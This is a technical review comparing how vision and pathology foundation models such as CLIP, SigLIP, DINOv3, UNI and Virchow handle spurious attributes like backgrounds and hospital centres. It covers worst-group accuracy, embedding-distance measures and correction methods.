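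The class names make this kind of mixing likely. "Urban car" and "country car" contain the words for the backgrounds, as do "waterbird" and "landbird". The class names in BFFHQ and BAR don't include the spurious attributes. PRISM made the probe worse on UrbanCars and Waterbirds and better on BFFHQ and BAR, where worst-group accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.7% with 1% of images breaking the usual pairing. Four datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, and PRISM-mini doesn't fit it, since it made the probe worse on BFFHQ and BAR too.

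## Does the pattern hold across architectures and pretraining datasets?

Most of the evidence so far comes from two of OpenAI's CLIP models, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14. Other models could have similar accuracy gaps without similar distances between groups, because a classifier can fail on some groups even when the groups within a class lie close together. Researchers have measured worst-group accuracy for many models but distances between groups for very few.

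### What changes from one model to the next

Released models differ in architecture, size, training objective and pretraining data, usually in several at once. A ResNet processes an image with small filters that slide across it. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and combines information across them. In a name such as ViT-B/32, the middle letter gives the model size (B for base, L for large, H for huge) and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. ViT-B/32 cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 49 patches, ViT-B/16 into 196 and ViT-L/14 into 256.

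OpenAI trained its CLIP models with the same objective on the same image-text pairs, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effects of architecture and size. But each image encoder has its own text encoder, so switching models changes both the image embeddings and the class embeddings, and a change in zero-shot accuracy can come from either.

### Zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds

Zhang and Ré reported Waterbirds results for five CLIP models and two CLOOB models. The last column of the table gives worst-group accuracy after contrastive adapting, their method for bringing groups together.

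| Model | Worst group | Average | Gap (points) | Worst group after contrastive adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 92.2% | 55.6 | 83.7% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 33.6% | 90.0% | 56.4 | 82.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.0% | 88.8% | 41.8 | 80.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.0% | 88.1% | 54.1 | 83.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 87.3% | 61.6 | 86.9% |
| CLOOB ResNet-50 | 41.6% | 60.4% | 18.8 | 83.0% |
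| CLOOB ResNet-50x4 | 24.1% | 51.1% | 27.0 | 85.8% |

All seven models fail on the worst group, so the problem isn't specific to ResNets or transformers. Larger models don't do better. Among the transformers, worst-group accuracy falls from 47.0% to 34.0% with smaller patches and to 25.7% with the larger network, and the larger CLOOB model is also worse than the smaller one. The 3-point difference between the two CLIP ResNets could be chance, since each waterbird group has only about 640 test images, but the other drops are too large to be chance.

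CLOOB's small gaps are misleading because they result from low average accuracy. About 77% of the birds are landbirds, so a classifier that always answered "landbird" would have a higher average accuracy than either CLOOB model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of CLOOB's training loss, because another team trained those models on different data.

The order of the CLIP models may say more about the prompts than about the images. Three sources give worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14:

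| Source | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | 47.0% | 25.7% |
| Adila and colleagues | 27.9% | 27.3% |
| *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* | 37.0% | 52.0% |

The larger model is much worse in one source, equal in another and better in the third. The last row's figures come from models that process only half of the image patches, which can also affect accuracy. In the same paper, this pruning raised worst-group accuracy from 50.8% to 59.3% for a different ViT-L/14, so it probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. If all three sources used OpenAI's weights, most of the disagreement must come from the prompts.

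The high-resolution ViT-L/14 that Mertia and colleagues used for Waterbirds scored 39.6% on the worst group. Other papers report 25.7% to 45.3% for the ordinary version with all its patches, so this result isn't evidence that resolution matters.

Contrastive adapting narrows the range of worst-group accuracy across models from 23 points to 6. It also nearly reverses their order. ViT-B/32 goes from best to worst, while ViT-L/14 and the larger CLOOB model go from the bottom to the top. The rank correlation between worst-group accuracy before and after adapting is −0.71, although with seven models chance would produce a correlation at least this strong nearly one time in ten. Poor zero-shot accuracy on the worst group therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a trained adapter will do with the same embeddings.

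### Linear probes on a larger model

Linear probes give a different picture of the larger CLIP model. The next table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 on four datasets:

| Dataset | Zero-shot, ResNet-50 | Zero-shot, ViT-L/14 | Probe, ResNet-50 | Probe, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6% | 25.7% | 7.9% | 65.9% |
| CelebA | 74.0% | 62.1% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| Living-17 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 53.3% | 84.0% |
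| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1% | 72.0% | 51.3% | 87.5% |

With ViT-L/14, the probe did better than with ResNet-50 on all four datasets, while zero-shot classification did worse on three of them. The larger model's image embeddings evidently make the classes easier to learn from labelled data, but its class-name embeddings are no better for classifying the images. Embedding size can't explain the probe's gains, because ViT-L/14 embeddings have fewer dimensions (768) than ResNet-50 embeddings (1,024).

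The gains are smallest on CelebA. Average accuracy was 94.7% with either model, and worst-group accuracy was still only 28.3%. With adapters, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 36.1% for ResNet-50 to 36.7% for ViT-L/14. The stronger model did little to offset the shortage of blond men in the training set, whereas Zhang and Ré's two versions of DFR, which rebalance the data, reached worst-group accuracies between 76% and 90% across the two models.

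This comparison changes architecture and size together, so the improvement could come from either. It also can't show whether the groups within a class moved closer together. In the additive model, a probe on skewed data improves if α grows, β shrinks, or the scatter within groups shrinks, and only a smaller β would mean that the groups are closer.

Holstege and colleagues got similar results from whitening with a ResNet-50 and a DINO ViT-B/16. The exception was CelebA, where rescaling each coordinate separately worked about as well as whitening with DINO. They fine-tuned both networks on the benchmarks, using different optimisers and numbers of epochs, so the results don't show how frozen DINO embeddings compare with frozen CLIP embeddings.

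### CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3 on UrbanCars

Mertia and colleagues provide the best comparison across training objectives. They trained linear probes on three frozen vision transformers of the same size class. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions, while DINOv3 learned from images alone. The task was UrbanCars, where the background and a second object usually match the car. The table also shows results after applying the paper's pair-based linear map.

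| Model | Probe, overall | Probe, worst group | With map, overall | With map, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.87% | 38.71% | 90.93% | 83.87% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 87.70% | 62.90% | 92.54% | 87.10% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 92.34% | 80.65% | 93.15% | 83.87% |

(The paper's main table gives 81.18% for CLIP's overall accuracy. The supplement's 83.87% is more likely to be right, since the text puts the gap at 45.16 points, which is 83.87 minus 38.71.)

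The gap is 45 points for CLIP, 25 for SigLIP and 12 for DINOv3. Each result comes from a single run, and the worst group has only 62 images, of which CLIP classified 24 correctly, SigLIP 39 and DINOv3 50. The difference between CLIP and DINOv3 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between SigLIP and DINOv3 is less certain. DINOv3 also did best when only the background or only the object was unusual. Its accuracy on the worst such groups was 86.29% and 87.90%, respectively, compared with 68.55% and 65.32% for CLIP.

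A linear probe on a strong image-only model can have a fairly small gap on a benchmark where the same kind of probe on CLIP fails badly. SigLIP also learned from captions and did much better than CLIP, so learning from captions doesn't explain the problem by itself. The three models differ in both pretraining images and objectives. A fair test of the objective would train the same network on the same images with each loss.

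With the linear map, the models are within two correctly classified images of each other on the worst group. Because adding a linear map essentially just changes the probe, CLIP's original embeddings must already have contained nearly as much linearly usable information about these cars as DINOv3's. That information was harder to find in CLIP's embeddings with ordinary training on skewed data. With the map, DINOv3 classified only two more images correctly than without it, which could easily be chance.

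Mertia and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to embeddings that are "less entangled to begin with". But they published similarities between groups only for CLIP, so for SigLIP and DINOv3 this explanation rests on the accuracies it is meant to explain.

Higher accuracy doesn't imply closer groups. Suppose a probe learns almost entirely from usual pairings and the scatter is equal in all directions. With weights of length 1, its average margin on rare images is

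(α² − β²) / √(α² + β²)

The earlier estimates for CLIP on UrbanCars, α = 0.15 and β = 0.14, give a margin of 0.014. A hypothetical model with α = 0.30 and β = 0.20 would have a margin ten times as large, 0.14, even though its groups would be further apart (0.40 instead of 0.28). DINOv3 might be like this, or it might actually place the groups closer together. Computing the three mean cosines for DINOv3, as Mertia and colleagues did for CLIP, would settle which.

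### Language models

Accuracy gaps also occur in models trained only on text. Zhang and Ré tested two GPT-Neo models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, both trained to predict the next word in the same collection of text. This training used no image-caption matching or contrastive loss, yet on CivilComments the larger model had the 58.8-point gap described earlier.

That gap may arise because the classifier rarely predicts "toxic", rather than from differences between demographic groups. The gap on Amazon reviews was small. Zhang and Ré's plot of same-class similarity covers CLIP models, so it provides no evidence about distances in text embeddings.

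Holstege and colleagues found that DeBERTa-v3-base had much higher worst-group accuracy than the older BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another. They think the most likely reason is that language models generally improved between the two. As with their image networks, they had first fine-tuned both models on the task, so the result applies to models trained on skewed data, not to pretrained text embeddings.

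### The same architecture with different pretraining data

Isolating the effect of pretraining data requires models that share an architecture and an objective. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* includes two such pairs, each with one model trained on OpenAI's data and one on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs. The paper is about reducing the compute needed to run CLIP, so the zero-shot figures below come from models with half their image patches removed. The removal method, FastV, keeps the patches that receive the most attention inside the network.

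| Dataset | ViT-B/32, OpenAI | ViT-B/32, LAION | ViT-L/14, OpenAI | ViT-L/14, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 37% | 25% | 52% | 58% |
| UrbanCars | 27% | 36% | 31% | 23% |
| CelebA | 79% | 69% | 80% | 75% |
| MetaShift | 76% | 79% | 90% | 83% |
| ImageNet-9 | 73% | 80% | 83% | 89% |

In MetaShift, the spurious attribute is the scene, with 11 contexts. ImageNet-9 tests whether a model still recognises objects placed on backgrounds from other classes.

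Neither pretraining dataset is consistently better. The LAION model did worse than the OpenAI model on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32 but better with ViT-L/14, and the opposite happened on UrbanCars. With both architectures, the OpenAI model did better on CelebA and the LAION model did better on ImageNet-9.

Most of these differences are hard to tell from noise. The paper's main experiment also includes the LAION ViT-L/14 with the same pruning, and its worst-group accuracy there differs from the table by about 1 to 5 points on these five datasets. The differences between pretraining datasets are 3 to 12 points. A large effect consistently favouring one source would have been visible, but a moderate one could be hidden. The two data sources also differ in size, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown whether the amount of data or its content mattered.

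In the same results, scores on MetaShift rose fairly steadily with model size. OpenAI's models scored 76% with ViT-B/32, 82% with ViT-B/16 and 90% with ViT-L/14. The LAION models' scores rose from 79% to 83%, then to 87% with ViT-H/14. Scores did not follow this order on Waterbirds, where ViT-H/14 scored 45% and the smaller ViT-L/14 scored 58%. Whether a larger model helps therefore seems to depend on the dataset.

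A more natural test would use real photographs of one kind of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, as the CounterAnimal benchmark does. The paper describes an attempt to include CounterAnimal as a fresh test, but it wasn't usable on the available computers in time for publication.

### Spurious inversion

The paper focuses mainly on the inversion described earlier, in which the background of an image matches the class prompt better than the object does. It calls this spurious inversion. According to the paper, birds vary widely in species and pose, while the water behind waterbirds looks much the same across photographs. The background could therefore match the class prompt more reliably than the bird itself does.

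To measure the pattern, the method takes the output embedding of every patch and reduces it to three coordinates. It smooths these over neighbouring patches and sorts the patches into three clusters. One cluster becomes the object and the rest become the background. A number called the Spurious Inversion Metric (SIM) then compares their similarities to a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird":

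SIM = the mean over groups of (background similarity − object similarity)

A positive SIM means that the background matches the prompt better. The paper uses the sign to predict whether blacking out the background will help. Its masking method blacks out everything except the object cluster, then runs the model again on half of the patches. These are the worst-group accuracies with the LAION ViT-L/14:

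| Dataset | Sign of SIM | Original model | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | + | 50.8% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | + | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| MetaShift | + | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| CelebA | − | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | − | 87.5% | 26.3% |
| OxfordPets | − | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Caltech101 | − | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-D | − | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the last three datasets, each group is a class, such as a breed of cat or dog in OxfordPets, so these datasets don't test for failures within a class. If the tie on ImageNet-D counts as correct, the sign is right for seven of the eight datasets. The probability of getting at least seven right by coin-flipping is 0.035. Without the tie, the sign is right for six of seven, and the probability of doing at least that well is 0.063.

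The paper then repeated the test with six CLIP variants: ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 with each pretraining dataset, ViT-B/16 with OpenAI's data, and ViT-H/14 with LAION's. This time the test was whether the sign predicted if masking would beat FastV, and it was right in 31 of 48 cases. It was wrong on MetaShift for all six models. Ties counted as errors here, unlike in the first test, and eight of the 17 errors are ties. Counting them as correct would give 39 of 48, and leaving them out would give 31 of 40.

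The two ViT-L/14 models score similarly, with six of eight for LAION and five of eight for OpenAI. The paper concludes that inversion comes from contrastive image-text training in general and not from the LAION collection. However, the way the method chooses the object cluster would make the two models' signs agree anyway.

### The sign depends on how the method labels the object

On datasets where the background is the expected spurious attribute, the method calls the cluster *least* similar to the prompt the object. If the three clusters have similarities s₁, s₂ and s₃, the object's similarity is the smallest of the three. The background's similarity is an average of the other two, which can't be lower, so

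SIM = background similarity − min(s₁, s₂, s₃) ≥ 0

For datasets like CelebA, where the spurious attribute belongs to the foreground, the method reverses the rule and labels a more similar cluster as the object, which pushes SIM towards a negative value. Small exceptions are possible because the method picks clusters by their mean embeddings but computes SIM from individual patches. As the method is described, the sign of SIM depends mostly on which rule the researchers chose for a dataset.

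The published signs fit this reading. The paper predicts that masking will help on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and MetaShift, and SIM is positive on those three for every CLIP variant. It predicts that masking will hurt or make no difference on the other five, and SIM is negative on all of them in the main experiment. If the labelling rule determines the sign, the 48 cases amount to eight predictions, each repeated for six models. The paper warns that the 48 cases aren't independent, though it doesn't give the labelling rule as the reason.

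Chance is also too weak a baseline, because masking usually does harm. Always predicting harm is correct for six of the eight datasets in the first test and 27 of the 48 cases in the second, compared with seven datasets and 31 cases for SIM. Choosing between masking and FastV by the sign of SIM gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 49.4% over the eight datasets, slightly below the 51.1% from always using FastV.

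The size of SIM could still carry information that its sign doesn't. The paper suggests that predictions are unreliable when SIM is near zero, since MetaShift has the smallest of the three positive values. MetaShift does have the smallest value for the two ViT-L/14 models and ViT-H/14. For the three smaller models, UrbanCars has an even smaller value, yet masking beats FastV on that dataset. The largest value in the comparison, 0.085, is for ViT-H/14 on Waterbirds, where masking scored 12% and FastV 45%.

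### Evidence that doesn't depend on the labelling rule

The idea of inversion is better supported than the metric, at least on Waterbirds. The paper also tested pruning that keeps the half of the patches most similar to the prompt, without labelling anything as object or background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 50.8% to 18.5%, and average accuracy fell from 77.8% to 56.5%, though accuracy should have held up if those patches mostly showed the bird. Five other pruning methods that keep the same number of patches all raised worst-group accuracy, to between 56.7% and 62.7%.

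Blacking out everything except the *least* similar cluster instead raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 66.5% and average accuracy to 81.0%, without any pruning. This suggests that the cluster usually contains the bird. Other ways of filling the masked area, such as blurring it, worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from removing the background rather than from the black pixels.

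UrbanCars is weaker evidence. Average accuracy was 51.2% before masking and 54.6% after, close to the roughly 50% that random guessing between two classes would get in every group. The rise in worst-group accuracy from 22.8% to 40.3% may therefore only mean that the predictions became less one-sided.

Even on Waterbirds, a high similarity between a patch of water and "a photo of a bird" doesn't prove that CLIP associates water with birds. The network mixes information between patches, so the output for a patch of water can include information about the bird next to it. CLIP's training also compares captions with the embedding of the whole image, which doesn't force each patch's output to describe its own part of the image.

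The masking result is more useful for explaining the failures. Removing the background from the same test images corrects some of the errors on rare pairings, so the background causes those errors. Masking can't show whether the cause is the distance between groups or the background content of the class embeddings, because it removes the whole term βq in the additive model, and a smaller β or a smaller q would also reduce that term. The worst group still has an error rate of about a third after masking, so imperfect masks or other causes must account for the rest.

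### Which comparisons measured distance

Almost all of these comparisons measured accuracy only:

| Factor | Models compared | What else changes | Result for accuracy | Test of distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | OpenAI's CLIP models | The text encoder | Zero-shot failures in all five on Waterbirds, with no steady gain from size; better probes with ViT-L/14 than with ResNet-50 | Same-class similarity, in a plot that also includes adapters |
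| Size, in text | Two GPT-Neo models | Little | A large gap on CivilComments, a small one on Amazon | None |
| Training objective | CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3 | Pretraining data | Probe gaps of 45, 25 and 12 points on UrbanCars | CLIP only |
| Pretraining data | CLIP with OpenAI's data and with LAION-2B | Amount of data | No consistent winner | None; SIM compares image patches with a prompt |
| Architecture and objective, after fine-tuning | ResNet-50 and a DINO ViT-B/16 | Fine-tuning method | Whitening helps both | None |

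## Does the same pattern appear in medical images?

The Waterbirds problem also occurs in pathology, with hospitals in place of backgrounds. Laboratories cut tissue into thin sections, stain them and scan them at high magnification, each in a slightly different way. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows lymph-node images from two Dutch hospitals, with the tissue from one markedly more purple than the tissue from the other.

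These differences allow a clear test in which the class is the type of cancer, or whether the tissue contains a tumour, and the attribute is the medical centre. Researchers can select equal numbers of images for every combination of class and centre, so that no group is rare and the centre doesn't predict the class. The images are also real, unlike those in UrbanCars. However, the attribute isn't purely technical, because hospitals may treat different kinds of patients.

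The models are pretrained on patches, which are small squares cut from the scans. Most of them used DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also learns from images alone, so pathology provides measurements of how image-only models arrange groups, which were missing for DINOv3 on UrbanCars.

The scanner seems to be an important part of a hospital's signature. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plots embeddings from the model Phikon-v2 for five Dutch centres. The three centres that use the same scanner form one cluster, while the other two, each with its own scanner, form separate clusters.

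### The robustness index

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres. Not every centre had every cancer. For each of the 20 available combinations, they took ten patches from each of ten slides.

Their measure, the robustness index, looks at the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch by cosine similarity:

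robustness index = neighbours with the same class / neighbours from the same centre

Suppose that 25 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its cancer type and its centre, 5 share only the cancer type, 15 share only the centre and 5 share neither. Then 30 have the same class and 40 come from the same centre, so the index is 30/40 = 0.75. (The actual index adds up the counts over all patches before dividing.)

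The table gives the index for six of the models, along with how accurately a linear classifier predicted the cancer type and the centre from the embeddings. The accuracies for the two Virchow models are based on the shorter of two versions of the embedding.

| Model | Robustness index | Cancer type | Medical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
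| Virchow | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |

Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI's index was 0.88, but the classifier identified the centre almost equally well from both models' embeddings. A linear classifier can identify the centre even if the centre affects only a few directions in the embedding space, whereas the index depends on how much the centre contributes to the overall distance between embeddings.

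The two Phikon models have the lowest indices in the table and the highest accuracy on cancer type. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of that accuracy comes from features of the centre and would not carry over to new hospitals.

### Is 1 the right dividing line?

An index of 1 doesn't always mean that class and centre matter equally. With two equally common classes and five equally common centres, random neighbours would share a class half the time and a centre a fifth of the time, giving an index of 2.5. In this dataset both chances are about 21%, so 1 is a fair dividing line between class mattering more and centre mattering more.

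The index also has a ceiling, because some neighbours would share a centre by chance even in an embedding organised entirely by biology. De Jong and colleagues write that the index would approach infinity for such an embedding, but with their mix of cancers and centres it would be about 4. For an embedding organised entirely by centre, it would be about 0.25.

Patches from the same slide are a further problem because they share both the class and the centre. The paper doesn't mention excluding them, and up to nine of a patch's 50 neighbours could come from its own slide. They add equally to the top and bottom of the fraction, which pulls the index towards 1. In the example above, leaving out nine such neighbours lowers the index from 30/40 (0.75) to 21/31 (0.68). Including them can't move an index from one side of 1 to the other, but it makes the models look more alike than they are.

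The same patches could inflate the accuracy of identifying hospitals, since a classifier may recognise the slide instead. An earlier experiment suggests that this isn't the main explanation. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) kept each patient's patches together when they split the data. Linear classifiers still identified the hospital almost perfectly on one dataset and with over 90% accuracy for most models on another.

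### PathoROB and its successor

The two teams joined forces on a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, used to test 20 models on 28 biological classes from 34 centres. All 20 showed robustness deficits. PathoROB's version of the index excludes patches from the same slide and ignores neighbours that share both properties or neither:

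new index = class only / (class only + centre only)

The earlier example gives 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25. The new index runs from 0 to 1, but the chance level still depends on the dataset. It is 0.5 for two classes and two centres in equal numbers. For PathoROB's oesophagus data, which have six classes and three centres, it is 2/7, or about 0.29, so an index of 0.5 on that dataset is well above chance.

Grisi and colleagues found that the index has a more serious limitation on Camelyon, a lymph-node dataset, because it compares models on different subsets of the images. The standard procedure uses only 11 neighbours per patch, and most of them share both the patch's class and its centre, so they don't count towards the index. Depending on the model, only 10–46% of patches have any neighbour that counts.

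Their alternative is a margin for every patch. Let d_class be its mean cosine distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres, and d_centre its mean distance to the five nearest patches of other classes from the same centre. Then

margin = (d_centre − d_class) / (d_centre + d_class)

The margin is positive when tissue of the same class from another hospital is closer than tissue of another class from the same hospital. The table shows results for Camelyon, which has two classes, tumour and normal, and tissue from two hospitals. The accuracies come from a nearest-neighbour vote. DINOv2-B was trained on ordinary photographs.

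| Model | Tumour or normal | Centre | New index | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
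| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

In Hibou-L's embedding space, a typical patch's nearest neighbor of the same class from the other hospital is about 2.6 times as far away as its nearest neighbor of the other class from its own hospital. Zhang and Ré describe this pattern, but it is much stronger here than on UrbanCars, where the corresponding average similarities were nearly equal.

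Seven of the 20 pathology models had negative median margins on Camelyon. Margins were generally higher on PathoROB's other two datasets: one model had a negative median on one dataset, and none did on the other. The models ranked similarly on all three datasets (rank correlations of about 0.9), which suggests that the arrangement depends on the model as well as the images.

It is less clear what makes a model better. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between PathoROB scores and the amount of pretraining data. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026), Yajnik, Asif and Minhas tested twelve pathology models with realistic image changes and found diminishing returns from model size. Specialised pretraining doesn't guarantee an improvement. DINOv2-B, which never trained on pathology data, has a higher margin on Camelyon than UNI, Phikon-v2 or Hibou-L, though it is worse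 at recognising tumours.

Training with text may help, but the results are mixed. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that co-developed PathoROB, reports that models trained on both images and text were among the most robust. Two such models, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, were near the top in all three of Grisi and colleagues' rankings. However, a third, MUSK, had an index of only 0.366 on Camelyon.

### A measure without class labels

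The silhouette score checks only whether images cluster by centre. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) applies it to 621 slides of six kinds of skin tumour from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. The paper averages the patch embeddings of each slide and reduces the result to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for mapping high-dimensional data. The score is near 0 when the two hospitals overlap on the map and near 1 when they form separate clusters.

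The models' scores ranged from 0.028 for KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP, which was trained on pathology images posted on Twitter. Across models, the correlation with the original robustness index was 0.89 in absolute value, so the two measures rank models similarly. But the silhouette score doesn't measure whether class matters more than centre. It also depends on the t-SNE map, which does not preserve distances faithfully. The mix of tumours also differs between the hospitals.

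Models with higher scores tended to classify tumours less accurately, but the link was weak. The score explained 43% of the variation in accuracy for a classifier that compares each slide with class averages, and 35% for one that learns which patches matter. With only eight models, neither result is clearly distinguishable from chance. PLIP, the least accurate and most clustered model, probably has a large influence on both.

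As with natural images, accuracy depended heavily on the classifier for some models. With GPFM, comparing slides with class averages gave 62.1% accuracy, while the learned classifier gave 80.9%.

### Do the errors come from the centre?

De Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each misclassified patch, they measured what share of the neighbours from the wrongly predicted class came from the patch's own centre. They used only breast and colon cancer, the two types available from all five centres, so the share would be about 20% if centres had no influence. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-class neighbours came from the same centre. The share was also above chance for every other model.

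This shows that most of the wrong votes come from tissue from the same hospital as the image being classified. It doesn't show how many errors would disappear if the embedding didn't encode the hospital, because nearly all neighbours in such an embedding may come from that hospital, including those that vote correctly.

De Jong and colleagues also found that logistic regression, which can give less weight to some directions, more often misclassified patches with centre-related errors. They take this as a sign that centres affect logistic regression too, but some patches may be hard to classify by any method.

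A better test changes how strongly the centre predicts the class in the training data. Kömen and colleagues did this in their 2024 paper with tumour and normal patches from two hospitals. The number of training patches stayed at 30,000, but their composition changed:

| Training data | Tumour share, hospital A | Tumour share, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Mildly skewed | 67% | 33% |
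| Strongly skewed | 83% | 17% |
| Fully confounded | 100% | 0% |

The test set always had the opposite pairing, with normal tissue from hospital A and tumours from hospital B. Linear probes trained on balanced data were over 90% accurate. Accuracy dropped significantly when the training data was strongly skewed, and fell below the 50% expected from guessing when the data was fully confounded.

In the fully confounded case, "tumour" and "hospital A" describe the same training images, so the probe can fit the labels using either property, and the geometry of the embeddings determines which one it uses. In the additive model, accuracy below 50% after such training suggests that the groups within a class were further apart than the classes.

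The directions in which the embeddings varied most also carried much of the information about the hospital. For UNI and Phikon, ten such directions identified the hospital almost as well as the full embedding did. This fits Holstege and colleagues' explanation for failures on natural images.

The exact accuracies are uncertain because the 10,000 test patches came from only four slides, at 2,500 patches per slide. Repeating the training five times on the same split doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

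### Where the centre reduces accuracy

Grisi and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment for 20 models on three datasets. They gradually raised the correlation between class and centre in the training data from zero to perfect, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each probe lost on balanced test data. Models with higher median margins lost less. The rank correlations for the three datasets were 0.88, 0.93 and 0.93 when the test images came from the same centres as the training images, and 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77 when they came from new centres.

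This is better evidence of a link between distance and robustness than Zhang and Ré's plot, because all the embeddings are frozen and there are no adapters. But it is still a correlation across models that differ in many ways. The old-style neighbour count predicted the losses about as well as the margin did, and both measures closely track how easily a nearest-neighbour vote identifies the centre.

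They also tested four models that produce one embedding for a whole slide, using prostate biopsies from two centres. PRISM had a median margin of 0.26 and lost 7.8% of its above-chance accuracy, averaged over all correlation strengths. TITAN had a margin of −0.30 and lost 18.9%. But MOOZY lost only 6.5% despite a slightly negative margin, so the margin does not fully determine the loss.

Centre information does much less harm when the training data contain every class from every centre. Hibou-L has almost the worst possible index on Camelyon, but a nearest-neighbour vote recognises tumours with 97.1% accuracy. As with the gibbons in Living-17, a tumour patch only has to be close to other tumour patches from the same centre for the vote to classify it correctly.

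The danger is greatest when one hospital contributes mostly cancer cases and another mostly healthy tissue. BIFOLD describes a model that classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. New hospitals are a separate problem because there are no labelled examples from them and their signatures may shift the embeddings in any direction.

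Changing the stain or scanner doesn't always cause large errors. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled staining and scanning. It reports encouraging robustness for UNI2-h (which it calls UNI-v2), Virchow and TITAN, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

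### Do corrections help?

The oldest correction, stain normalisation, adjusts the colours of all images to a common reference. In the 2024 experiments by Kömen and colleagues, linear probes on most models could still identify the hospital with over 97% accuracy on Camelyon after normalisation. Normalisation improved tumour recognition after training on skewed data, but accuracy in the fully confounded case stayed below chance.

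Another approach, batch correction, adjusts the embeddings to remove systematic differences between centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, the PathoROB team found that even combining batch correction with stain normalisation did not eliminate the drops in accuracy.

Fine-tuning the model itself has produced larger changes in the index. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows the change on Camelyon for four of them:

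| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 |

Before fine-tuning, automatic clustering of Phikon-v2's embeddings matched the medical centres fairly well and had no relation to whether the tissue contained a tumour. Afterwards, it matched tumour status and had almost no relation to the centre. None of the five centres supplied fine-tuning data, so the change wasn't limited to the hospitals used for fine-tuning.

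Performance on other tasks mostly improved a little. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten models gained. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off, but on patch-level tasks only eight models improved in the overall ranking, while one was unchanged and one was slightly worse. They have released two of the models but haven't described the training method, so other researchers can't reproduce the result.

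*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method called SPECTRA, which trains on images of the same tissue under many combinations of stain and scanner. SPECTRA pulls together the embeddings of the same spot under two combinations and pushes apart those of different spots. When the model has to match a spot across two combinations, the wrong candidates all have the same stain and scanner as the right one, so recognising the stain or scanner doesn't help to find the match.

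SPECTRA raised the average index for all seven models tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. Those gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the paper used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Tests that were not used for that decision provide better evidence. Average accuracy at predicting gene activity improved for every model, as did the average score on 38 slide-level classification tasks. However, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) got worse for several models.

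On PathoROB's own three datasets, the average nearest-neighbour accuracy for recognising the class changed by only −0.5 to +0.3 percentage points, even where the index rose sharply. This is further evidence that distance between centres does little harm on balanced data.
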